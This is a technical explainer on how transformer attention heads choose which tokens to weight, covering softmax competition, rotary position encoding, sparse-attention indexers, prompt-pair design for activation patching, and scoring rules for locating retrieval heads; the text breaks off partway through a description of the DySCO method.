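# How Language Models Select Which Inputs to Attend To, and How to Locate the Circuits Responsible

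## How a language model weighs the tokens in its input

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The dominant design for these networks is the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer processes every position in a text in parallel, and information moves between positions only through attention. At each position, attention assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one. To answer a question from a long document, a model must put large weights on the few words that contain the answer, and to complete a name, it must put them on an earlier mention of that name.

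Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reconstruct a network's computation from its internal values, can read these weights directly, but explaining them is harder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still struggles to answer "why did the model attend to this token?"

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

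A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. How a word is split can depend on where it appears. In their example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Anyone who studies attention has to watch for this, since the same name may fill one position in one sentence and two in the next.

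The model looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates at every token position. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The rest of the network is a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. It processes each position separately with the same weights, so it can recombine information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

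Both parts add their output to the residual stream and leave in place what was there. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the whole computation unrolls into a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to mechanistic work on transformers:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_{k,i} + \text{MLP}_{k,i}\right)$$

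Here $\text{Attn}_{k,i}$ and $\text{MLP}_{k,i}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ add at position $i$. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a number for each vocabulary entry, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token.

This sum lets researchers try to trace an attention weight back to its causes. A component in layer 20 can read something that a component in layer 3 wrote because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream unless a later component deletes it. However, real models rescale the vector before each component reads it (layer normalisation), so a breakdown of the sum into contributions applies to only one input at a time and must include that input's scaling factor.

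### Queries, keys and weights

The attention part of a layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, and each one compressed the 512-entry stream into vectors of 64 entries.

Take one head as it updates the token at position $i$, the query token, by reading the token at position $j$, the key token. Three of the head's learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value:

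$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query represents what the head seeks on behalf of token $i$. The key represents what token $j$ offers for matching, and the value is what token $j$ passes on if the head reads it. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. The scaling is meant to help training. If the $d$ entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so with 64 entries its typical size is 8. The next step turns a gap of 8 into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large differences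 leave almost no gradient to learn from. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces the typical size to 1.

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

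$$\text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The literature uses the word "score" inconsistently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the matrix that the softmax outputs, while *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the softmax's inputs. A head can raise one of these quantities while the other falls.

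### Why a token can lose weight without changing

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises to 3, its exponential becomes 20.09 and the total becomes 28.47. The first token's weight then falls from 0.67 to about 0.26, even though its key and score haven't changed.

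The ratio between the weights of the first and third tokens did stay constant, at about 7.4 to 1 in both cases, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes none of the weights, and a score of 5 is uninformative without the other scores. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare entries of a head's matrices across different query tokens, and found no clearly right way to normalise them.

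A token's weight also depends on how many other tokens there are. A token that scores 5 higher than each of two others gets 99% of the weight, but only about 13% with the same lead over a thousand others. An explanation of attention that holds for a ten-word prompt may therefore require a much larger score gap to hold for a long document.

An explanation of a single score is therefore limited. Kamath and colleagues, who break scores into parts, say their method does not directly explain the weights, because the weights also depend on why other tokens scored low. They could inspect the negative contributions by hand but had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

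### The causal mask and rotary position encoding

A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token, so the causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight, which is why the sums above run only over $l \le i$. The first token can attend only to itself. Every permitted token gets a weight above zero and the weights sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, regardless of its content.

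Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas so far depends on word order. If two tokens have the same residual vector, they get the same score wherever they appear. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each embedding, which made position part of the residual stream. Modern models typically use rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. It acts on queries and keys inside each head. According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), any such scheme has to make the score for the same key vary with its position while preserving the head's ability to tell different tokens apart.

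Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats every pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and only the distance between the tokens remains:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for a gap of $j-i$ positions. The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest turns by one radian per token, so a gap of three tokens almost reverses its contribution. The slowest turns by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian per token, so a gap of a thousand tokens turns it by only about six degrees.

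Su and colleagues argued that this rotation makes scores decay with distance, which is useful if distant words matter less. The claim became widely accepted, but it is too strong. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key exists whose score peaks at exactly that distance. It also shows that with random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it doesn't decay. The decay argument assumes that the query and key point the same way before rotation. If they don't, rotation can raise their score. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the researchers found heads that use the fast pairs to attend to the previous token, whatever that token is. Most heads relied on the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning.

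Models may still favour nearby text to some extent. In controlled experiments, *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) found that conventional rotary encoding acts like a bounded preference for local context, and that it can hurt tasks where a model needs distant tokens regardless of position. Some designs separate the influence of content from that of position. In DeepSeek's models, only some of the query and key entries rotate, and the attention score is the sum of a content term and a position term (*Tucker Attention*, 2026). Most other models mix the two influences.

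### Where a head reads and what it passes on

Substitute the definitions of query and key into the score, leave position aside, and the separate vectors disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit, built around the combined matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, built around $W_O W_V$, determines what the head passes on from those tokens. An OV circuit may simply copy tokens. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of 12 heads appeared to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to.

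An attention head computes the weight on a token separately from the information it passes on from that token, and this can cause errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The same head must then also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". This happens because "in" or "at" affects the weight on "keep" through the QK circuit, but what the head passes on comes from "keep" alone. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their small models.

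The score is bilinear in the two residual vectors, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is fixed. Since $x_i$ and $x_j$ are each sums of the embedding and the outputs of earlier components, the score is the sum of the contributions from every pairing of a query-side part with a key-side part. For a head in the second layer of a model with twelve heads per layer, the residual stream at each position has 14 parts: the embedding, twelve head outputs and one MLP output. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 terms, which add up exactly to the score once the input's normalisation factor is applied. The decomposition also works with rotary encoding, because the rotation is a fixed matrix for any given distance between tokens. It does not extend to the attention weights, because the softmax that produces them is nonlinear.

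The combined matrix also has low rank. In the original transformer, a head's scores could depend on at most 64 independent directions of the 512 on each of the query and key sides. An earlier component may write relevant information into the residual stream without affecting a particular head's scores, if it writes in directions that $W_Q$ or $W_K$ discards.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

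A list of 196 terms shows which components contributed to a score, but each term is still a product of unlabelled vectors. To interpret the vectors, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent a recognisable property of the input, such as "this is a first name". Single entries of a vector are rarely interpretable, since one entry often responds to several unrelated properties. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover the individual features. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as a sum of the corresponding directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a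 penalty on the strengths, $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $D$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours having few nonzero strengths. People or automated tools then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. Barez and colleagues consider the underlying assumption, that concepts correspond to linear directions, a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

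### What needs explaining

Kamath and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An earlier Anthropic method traced this output to the "Sally" token in the first sentence. That method treated the attention weights as fixed to keep its arithmetic linear, so it could show only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues rightly call unhelpful. It did not explain why the model attended to that token rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

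Softmax competition makes the question more precise. For the token at $j$ to beat a rival at $l$, what counts is the gap between their scores:

$$s_{ij} - s_{il} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_l)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

To explain why a head attends to a particular token, researchers have to identify what the residual stream holds at the query token in the directions that $W_Q$ reads, and what it holds at the attended token, but not at the other tokens, in the directions that $W_K$ reads. They also have to identify which components wrote both: the embeddings, the MLPs or the heads of earlier layers. When an earlier head wrote the information, this is called composition. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds what followed the last occurrence of the current token. With rotary encoding, distance is the only influence that no component needs to have written, because the head itself rotates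 each key according to its distance from the query token.

The vectors at the query and key positions can encode the same label in different directions. Lee and colleagues trained a single head on an artificial task with 16 vectors, each of which carried two hidden labels and one of ten payloads. A separate selector vector carried the labels of one of the 16, but in different, randomly chosen directions, and the head had to find the match and report its payload. It reached 99% accuracy in nearly all settings, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ learned to map the two sets of directions onto each other. The researchers knew the labels and where to find them because they had built the task themselves, whereas in a language model they have to discover both the labels and the components that write them.

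## Choosing the behaviour, the model and the comparison prompts

To find out what an attention head in a trained language model responds to, researchers compare two prompts with a controlled difference that should make the model attend to different tokens. They choose the behaviour, the model and the prompts before measuring anything, and these choices affect what the comparison can show.

### What to explain

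The smallest target is a single attention event, in which one head gives one token a large weight on one prompt, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. A researcher can break the score down completely, but the breakdown covers only that prompt. It can't show that the head attends to names, since a head that attends to whatever followed the last "Aunt" would behave the same way on it.

A general claim about what a head does needs testing on many prompts, and the results support it only across the ways those prompts vary. If the fruit always comes second in the list, you can't tell a head that attends to fruit from one that attends to the second item. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) located heads in Llama-70B that pick out the list item matching a description. The heads they found using object categories worked almost as well for picking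 out people by profession but hardly at all for picking out rhyming words, so it would be too broad to say that these heads find whatever the question asks for.

Researchers can also start from a behaviour, such as naming the right item, and ask which heads together produce it. The conclusion is then about the model's output. A head may attend to the right item on every prompt without affecting the answer, and several heads may do the same job. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that intervening on one head was often too weak to change what the model wrote.

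In every case, the model must be able to do the task. The same researchers evaluated the attention heads they studied only on examples the model answered correctly. This keeps guesses out of the data, but the results describe how the model succeeds without explaining why it fails.

### A worked pair of prompts

Many of these comparisons use activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves an internal value, copies it into a run on a destination prompt, and looks at what changes. Suppose the value is one head's query vector at the last token, and the prompts are these:

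| | List | Question after the list | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | hammer, plum, violin, sofa | Find the fruit | plum |
| Destination prompt | truck, drum, peach, lamp | Find the vehicle | truck |

If the model still answers "truck" after the copy, the query made no difference to the answer. If the model answers "peach", the query carried the category. "Drum" would suggest that the query carried a position, since "plum" was second in its own list. "Plum", which is not in the destination list, would mean that the query carried the answer itself.

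The pair can separate these possibilities because it follows Sen Sharma and colleagues' rules. The two descriptions differ, the lists have no items in common, and at least one item in the destination list fits the source description. The source answer, the destination answer and the answer expected after patching all differ. The researchers also averaged the query over versions of the source prompt that put the answer at different places in the list, to remove information about order. This made the patch slightly more effective.

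A simpler design, which keeps one list and changes only "fruit" to "vehicle", is better for comparing attention directly. The question comes after the list, so the causal mask guarantees that every list token has the same key in both runs, and any shift of attention among the items must come from the query. This design is poor for patching, though. If both prompts contain "truck, drum, peach, lamp", the source answer, "peach", is third in both lists, so a model that answers "peach" after the copy could be using the category, the position or the word.

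The prompts "plum, hammer. Find the fruit" and "drum, lamp, sofa, peach, tricycle. Which of these could you ride?" are a poorly matched pair. If a head scores the right item 3 higher than each wrong one in both prompts, that item gets 95% of the weight on the list when there is one wrong item but 83% when there are four, even though the match is equally good. The right item also moves from the start of the list to the end, next to the question, so a head that merely favours nearby tokens would seem to find vehicles. Finally, "tricycle" may take several tokens where "plum" takes one, and the model's preference for the first fragment of a word is not comparable with its preference for a whole word.

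Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a case study in which confounds like these, namely length, position or surface appearance, could explain the high score of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. In their own comparison of methods for detecting malicious instructions, they put every text into the same template. They located the start and end of each part from fixed offsets in the template, then checked that the tokens there decoded to the intended text. Searching for a string instead can match the wrong copy of a repeated phrase.

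The order of the list and the question needs the same care, because a pair of prompts that mixes the orders compares two mechanisms, even though the answers may be the same. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, the heads they had found showed little causal effect. The model relied more on checking each item as it read the list and storing the result at that item's position. It can't do this when the question comes last, because the causal mask prevents an item's vector from depending on a later question.

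### Four measures, and where they disagree

**Attention weight** is the easiest quantity to read, but it depends on the competing tokens, as the careless pair shows, and doesn't measure what the head passes on. A token with a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is close to zero. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore chose heads by the effect of copying their queries, without considering where the heads attended. They saw only afterwards that the chosen heads' combined attention fell on the matching items.

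The **attention score** splits exactly into contributions from earlier components. The useful measure is the gap between two tokens' scores for the same query. In the one-list design, the gap between "truck" and "peach" should change sign when the question changes. Like the weight, the score gives no information about the output.

A model computes a logit for each possible next token, and the logits determine the tokens' probabilities. **Logit difference** can mean the gap between two answers' logits in one run, or the change in one answer's logit between two runs. Sen Sharma and colleagues used the change between runs, and preferred logits to probabilities because logits respond more linearly to an intervention. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the gap is the first answer's logit minus the second's. Raising the gap from −6 to −3 raises the first answer's probability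 from 0.2% to 5%, while an equal increase from −1 to 2 raises it from 27% to 88%. Tracking only one answer's logit can mislead, because it can rise along with all the others and leave the model's choice unchanged. Measuring the gap between two answers avoids this problem but doesn't show whether a third answer has overtaken both.

**Accuracy** is the measure closest to the behaviour itself. In this study, it is the share of patched runs in which the expected item beats every other item in the list, so it misses any effect too small to change which item wins. Two results can have similar logit increases but very different accuracy. Patching raised the expected item's logit by an average of 7.33 for people and their professions and 7.02 for landmarks and their countries, but the item won 84% of the time in the first case and only 58% in the second.

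### Layers with restricted attention

The formulas for an ordinary attention head assume that it can attend to every earlier token. In many current models, the heads in some layers can't, which affects where to search for a circuit.

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so a head in that layer can't pick out a distant word. The first token also soon drops out of the window, which matters for attention sinks. The head can still help relay information from further back, since a window of $n$ tokens in each of $L$ layers allows a path of roughly $L \times n$ tokens in principle. In practice the reach seems to be much shorter. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a 40-layer model, describes rebuilding the window layers' stored state from only the last $n$ tokens, with negligible loss of performance. The model's first two layers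 use windows alone, and the other 38 combine a window with access to the whole context.

Hybrid models have full attention in only some layers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models that Gupta and Tembey studied, has it in ten layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). A search for attention heads covers only those ten. If it finds nothing, the model may still be selecting tokens in the other layers, which also move information between positions but produce no matrix of attention weights to inspect.

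### Indexers that choose tokens before attention runs

Some models select tokens in a separate step. The primary account of the best-known design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, is *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small network called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention heads then work only with the highest scorers. For a query token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the index score is

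$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w^I_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\right)$$

The indexer has $H^I$ heads, separate from the main attention heads. It computes a query $q^I_{t,j}$ and a weight $w^I_{t,j}$ for each of its heads from the query token, and a single key $k^I_s$, shared by all of its heads, from each earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and every main head in the layer applies its ordinary softmax to those tokens only. In a text of 128K tokens, that is one token in 64. The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens, but this takes so little computation that the layer as a whole needs far less than it would with full attention.

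Because of the ReLU, a mismatch in one indexer head doesn't count against a token. For example, if two indexer heads have weights 1 and 0.5, a token with dot products 2 and −3 gets an index score of 2, and a token with dot products 1 and 1.5 gets 1.75. Without the ReLU, the first token would score 0.5 and lose. Each dot product is a low-rank bilinear interaction, like the attention score, but the sum is not, although *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) describes the whole index score this way. An exact breakdown into pairs of contributions therefore has to be done one indexer head at a time. *StreamIndex* (2026) points out that one token's index score doesn't depend on any other token's, so the indexer is simpler than attention in this respect, and tokens compete only at the cut-off.

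DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main heads. In a warm-up stage the developers froze the rest of the model and left full attention on. For each query token they added up the attention weights of all heads and rescaled the total to sum to one, which gave a target distribution $p_t$. The indexer then learned to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

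where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the next stage, over 943.7 billion tokens, the developers switched selection on and trained everything, with the indexer now matching the heads on the selected tokens only. Throughout, the indexer learned only from this imitation loss, and the main model only from predicting text. An indexer's selection is therefore a forecast of where the heads would attend, with no direct training signal about which tokens help the answer.

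Even though attention is summed over heads, an indexer that matched its target perfectly would keep any token that a single head attends to strongly. At most 2,048 tokens can each hold 1/2,048 or more of the total. In a layer with 128 heads, any token that gets more than a sixteenth of one head's weight passes that mark, so it would be among the 2,048 kept. Attention spread thinly over many tokens can still be lost. *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) reports a case in Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the true top 2,048 tokens by summed attention raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by under 4% at 64K tokens but by 145% at 128K, compared with 61% for a trained indexer. For the latest tokens, the top 2,048 held only 43% of the first layer's attention.

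Attention is harder to interpret in later DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an indexer that chooses among compressed entries, each a learned blend of neighbouring tokens, so an attention weight no longer corresponds to a single token. Each head's softmax also includes a learned term that corresponds to no token, which lets the weights sum to less than one. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of the network, one early indexer also fixes the candidates that later indexers can search. A selection made several layers earlier can therefore prevent a head from attending to a token.

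Compression also makes prompt design harder. Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Weak Spots*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base a piece of code to complete and changed only the length of a decorative comment above it. The preferred completion switched between the correct "8" and the wrong "32" every two tokens, in a cycle of four that matches the model's compression interval. In prompts of 128K tokens, retrieval accuracy in this model family differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on where the target fell in the cycle. The groups of prompts had the same length, question position and average target position, so those factors can't explain the gap. Averaging accuracy over positions hides the effect. A small compressed model trained for the study nearly equalled its full-attention counterpart in mean accuracy, but at its worst position it scored 9.9%, while the counterpart scored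 58.4%. In such models, both prompts in a pair should place the target at the same point in the cycle.

### What is known about how indexers select

There is little evidence about which tokens indexers pick. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the most detailed account, from a DeepSeek-style indexer run on one prompt of about 6,000 tokens. The prompt contained 78 near-identical lines, each pairing a key with a value, and a question about one of the values. In the layer studied, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the correct line for the question tokens, compared with an average of 22% per line. Within the correct line, it picked the key, the value and the "is:" between them more often than the other tokens. The test was easy, though, because the indexer could choose about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 tokens outside the local window. Choosing at random would have selected about a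 fifth of every line.

The selected tokens overlapped only 56–66% with the true top 2,048 but kept 95–98% of the attention weight. That weight is an average over heads, so it could hide a large loss in any one of them. *LISA* (2026) shows another indexer's choices on two examples, which it calls illustrative. The indexer chose mostly recent tokens, along with some punctuation and the attention sink.

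The LongCat developers removed every second indexer from a trained model and made pairs of layers share the remaining one. Retrieval accuracy at 128K tokens fell to 70%, while a model trained to share indexers this way reached 96%. Neighbouring layers attend to many of the same tokens, but they evidently differ on some that matter for retrieval.

None of these studies traces an indexer's queries and keys back to the components that produced them. The design should suit this kind of tracing, because the indexer affects the main heads only through the set of tokens it selects. *HISA* (2026) relies on this separation to replace the selection step with a faster one while leaving the later attention unchanged. A researcher could also intervene at the selection step, forcing one token into or out of the set to see whether the answer changes.

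### Recording the weights

Fast attention code usually doesn't return attention weights. It processes the text in blocks, adds up the head's output as it goes, and never stores the full matrix of weights. For a single head and 128K tokens, that matrix would have about 17 billion entries and take up 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to slower "eager" attention code for the one method in their comparison that needed the weights. The LongCat developers recomputed the weights, the selection and a normalised form of the index scores with a separate reference implementation.

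Recomputing a few rows of attention weights is often enough. A researcher can save the queries at the tokens of interest and all the keys, after normalisation and rotation, and then apply the mask and the softmax. One row for 128K tokens takes a quarter of a megabyte. Multiplying the recomputed weights by the saved values should reproduce the head's output, and if it doesn't, a step is missing. If the model uses an indexer to select tokens, the softmax must run over only those tokens. Running it over the whole text shows where the head would have attended under full attention, rather than where it did attend.

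Plots of attention weights can also mislead. The LongCat heatmaps cap the colour scale at 0.001 to make faint long-range attention visible, so a token with a weight of 0.001 looks as bright as one with the layer's largest weight, about 0.26.

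## Finding candidate heads from where they attend

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them probably play no part in any given behaviour. To find candidates, the researcher states where a head responsible for the behaviour should attend, then scores every head by how closely its attention weights match. This takes one ordinary run per prompt, whereas disabling heads one at a time takes a separate run for every head on every prompt. High-scoring heads remain candidates until other tests confirm that they affect the answer.

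Which heads are selected depends on what counts as a match. The rule for induction heads is simple, since the induction score measures attention from a repeated token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. For heads that find a fact in a long document, researchers have used several rules, which often select different heads.

### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, coined the term "retrieval head" and proposed the best-known rule. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head "copies" a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model then writes that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the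 needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "under the blue clay pot", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's largest weight falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| under | "under" in the needle | yes |
| the | the first token of the prompt | no |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
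| clay | "blue" in the needle | no |
| pot | "pot" in the needle | yes |

The head scores 3/5, or 0.6. It gets no credit for "clay", even though it was attending to the needle at the time. A weight of 0.05 on "pot" counts as much as one of 0.9, provided no other token gets more.

When the head attends to "pot", the model has just written "clay", so the head is attending to whatever followed "clay" in the needle, as an induction head would. Only the start of the answer requires the model to find the needle from the question. *HeadMem* (2026), which uses retrieval heads to build a compact memory of a text, found that its own retrieval scores correlated with induction scores across all heads. A high retrieval score may therefore mostly reflect an ability to continue a passage the model has already begun to repeat.

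Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. They ran about 600 tests per model, combining three sets of needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored exactly zero. About 3–6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, though the paper's headline figure is under 5%. Chat-tuned and long-context versions of a model used largely the same heads for retrieval as the original, with correlations above 0.8 between their head scores.

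To check whether these heads matter, the researchers disabled the highest scorers and ran new needle tests. With 50 heads disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluent sentences. For example, when the needle named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the top activity in San Francisco, a model with its retrieval heads disabled recommended the beach.

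Disabling retrieval heads also affected performance outside needle tests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It made little difference when the model answered general questions directly from memory, but it lowered scores when the model reasoned step by step, probably because the model then has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

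### Heads that find text without copying it

Suppose a document says "Marta keeps bees" and the question is who might sell honey. A head that attends to "bees" while the model writes "Marta" gets a retrieval score of zero, even though "bees" is the relevant word. Every head also scores zero when the right answer is "yes" and that word isn't in the document.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. They measured how much attention the tokens of the question pay to the relevant passages:

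$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $D^*$ the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A^h_{ij}$ the attention weight of head $h$ from token $i$ to token $j$. If a question has two tokens, and a head assigns 0.3 of the first token's attention and 0.1 of the second's to the relevant passage, the head scores 0.2. The final score is the average over a set of examples. The method needs labels for the relevant passages but no answers, and it measures attention while the model processes the question, before it generates any text.

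They scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations. Only 8 of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by retrieval score. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail needle tests almost completely, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less harm. This is surprising because the researchers had picked the copying heads using needle tests and the query-focused heads using ordinary conversations.

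The new method changed both the scoring rule and the text used for scoring, so the researchers also varied them separately. They ranked passages by the attention of 16 heads and measured the percentage of relevant passages that came out on top:

| How the 16 heads were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Retrieval score, needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| QRscore, needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
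| QRscore, encyclopedia questions | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

For Qwen, most of the improvement over the copying heads came from the scoring rule. For Llama, the rule and the text contributed about equally. This comparison somewhat favours the QRscore, because attention to relevant passages is both the measure of success and the basis for the QRscore's selection of heads. The disabling experiment doesn't have this problem.

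The heads were also useful for choosing what the model reads. When Llama-3.1-8B was given only the passages these heads ranked highest, its results on two long-document tasks improved by over 10% compared with reading the full text. The gains were smaller on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, where the selected heads scored 49.7 and an existing method that uses all the heads scored 48.5. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the selected heads scored 50.1, below the 51.9 of a slower method in which the model writes out a ranking.

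A head can get a high QRscore simply by favouring the part of the text where the evidence is. When ranking passages, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this bias by subtracting the attention each passage received when the question was just "N/A". *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, applies the same correction when scoring heads. Suppose one head puts 0.30 of its attention weight on the evidence with the real question and 0.28 with an uninformative one, while another puts 0.12 and 0.01. After the correction, the second head scores higher, 0.11 to 0.02, although it attends less to the evidence.

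### Training, decoding and head width

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) uses retrieval heads to improve models through training, which also tests whether screening identifies important heads. Its method, RetMask, disables a model's retrieval heads and collects responses from both the damaged and the intact model. It then trains the intact model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the intact model's responses more likely relative to the damaged model's.

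On HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at 128K tokens from 46.40 to 48.68, even though the training prompts averaged only 64 tokens. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads gave 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.89 points at that length, and disabling heads at random worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, since otherwise the remaining heads make up for the disabled ones. This fits their results, but they tested only four models, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

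*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that changes a model's attention as it writes but leaves its parameters alone. The method was motivated by an experiment on why long inputs cause errors. Qwen3-8B received a list of links between points and had to follow a path, which requires finding one particular link at each step. As the list grew to 32K tokens, the model's accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its query-focused heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but competition from thousands of other tokens had sharply reduced the attention they gave it.

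DySCO tries to undo this dilution in three steps, which it repeats for every token the model writes:

1. It runs the model only as far as the layers with the query-focused heads and averages their attention weights, mixing in the average from earlier steps.
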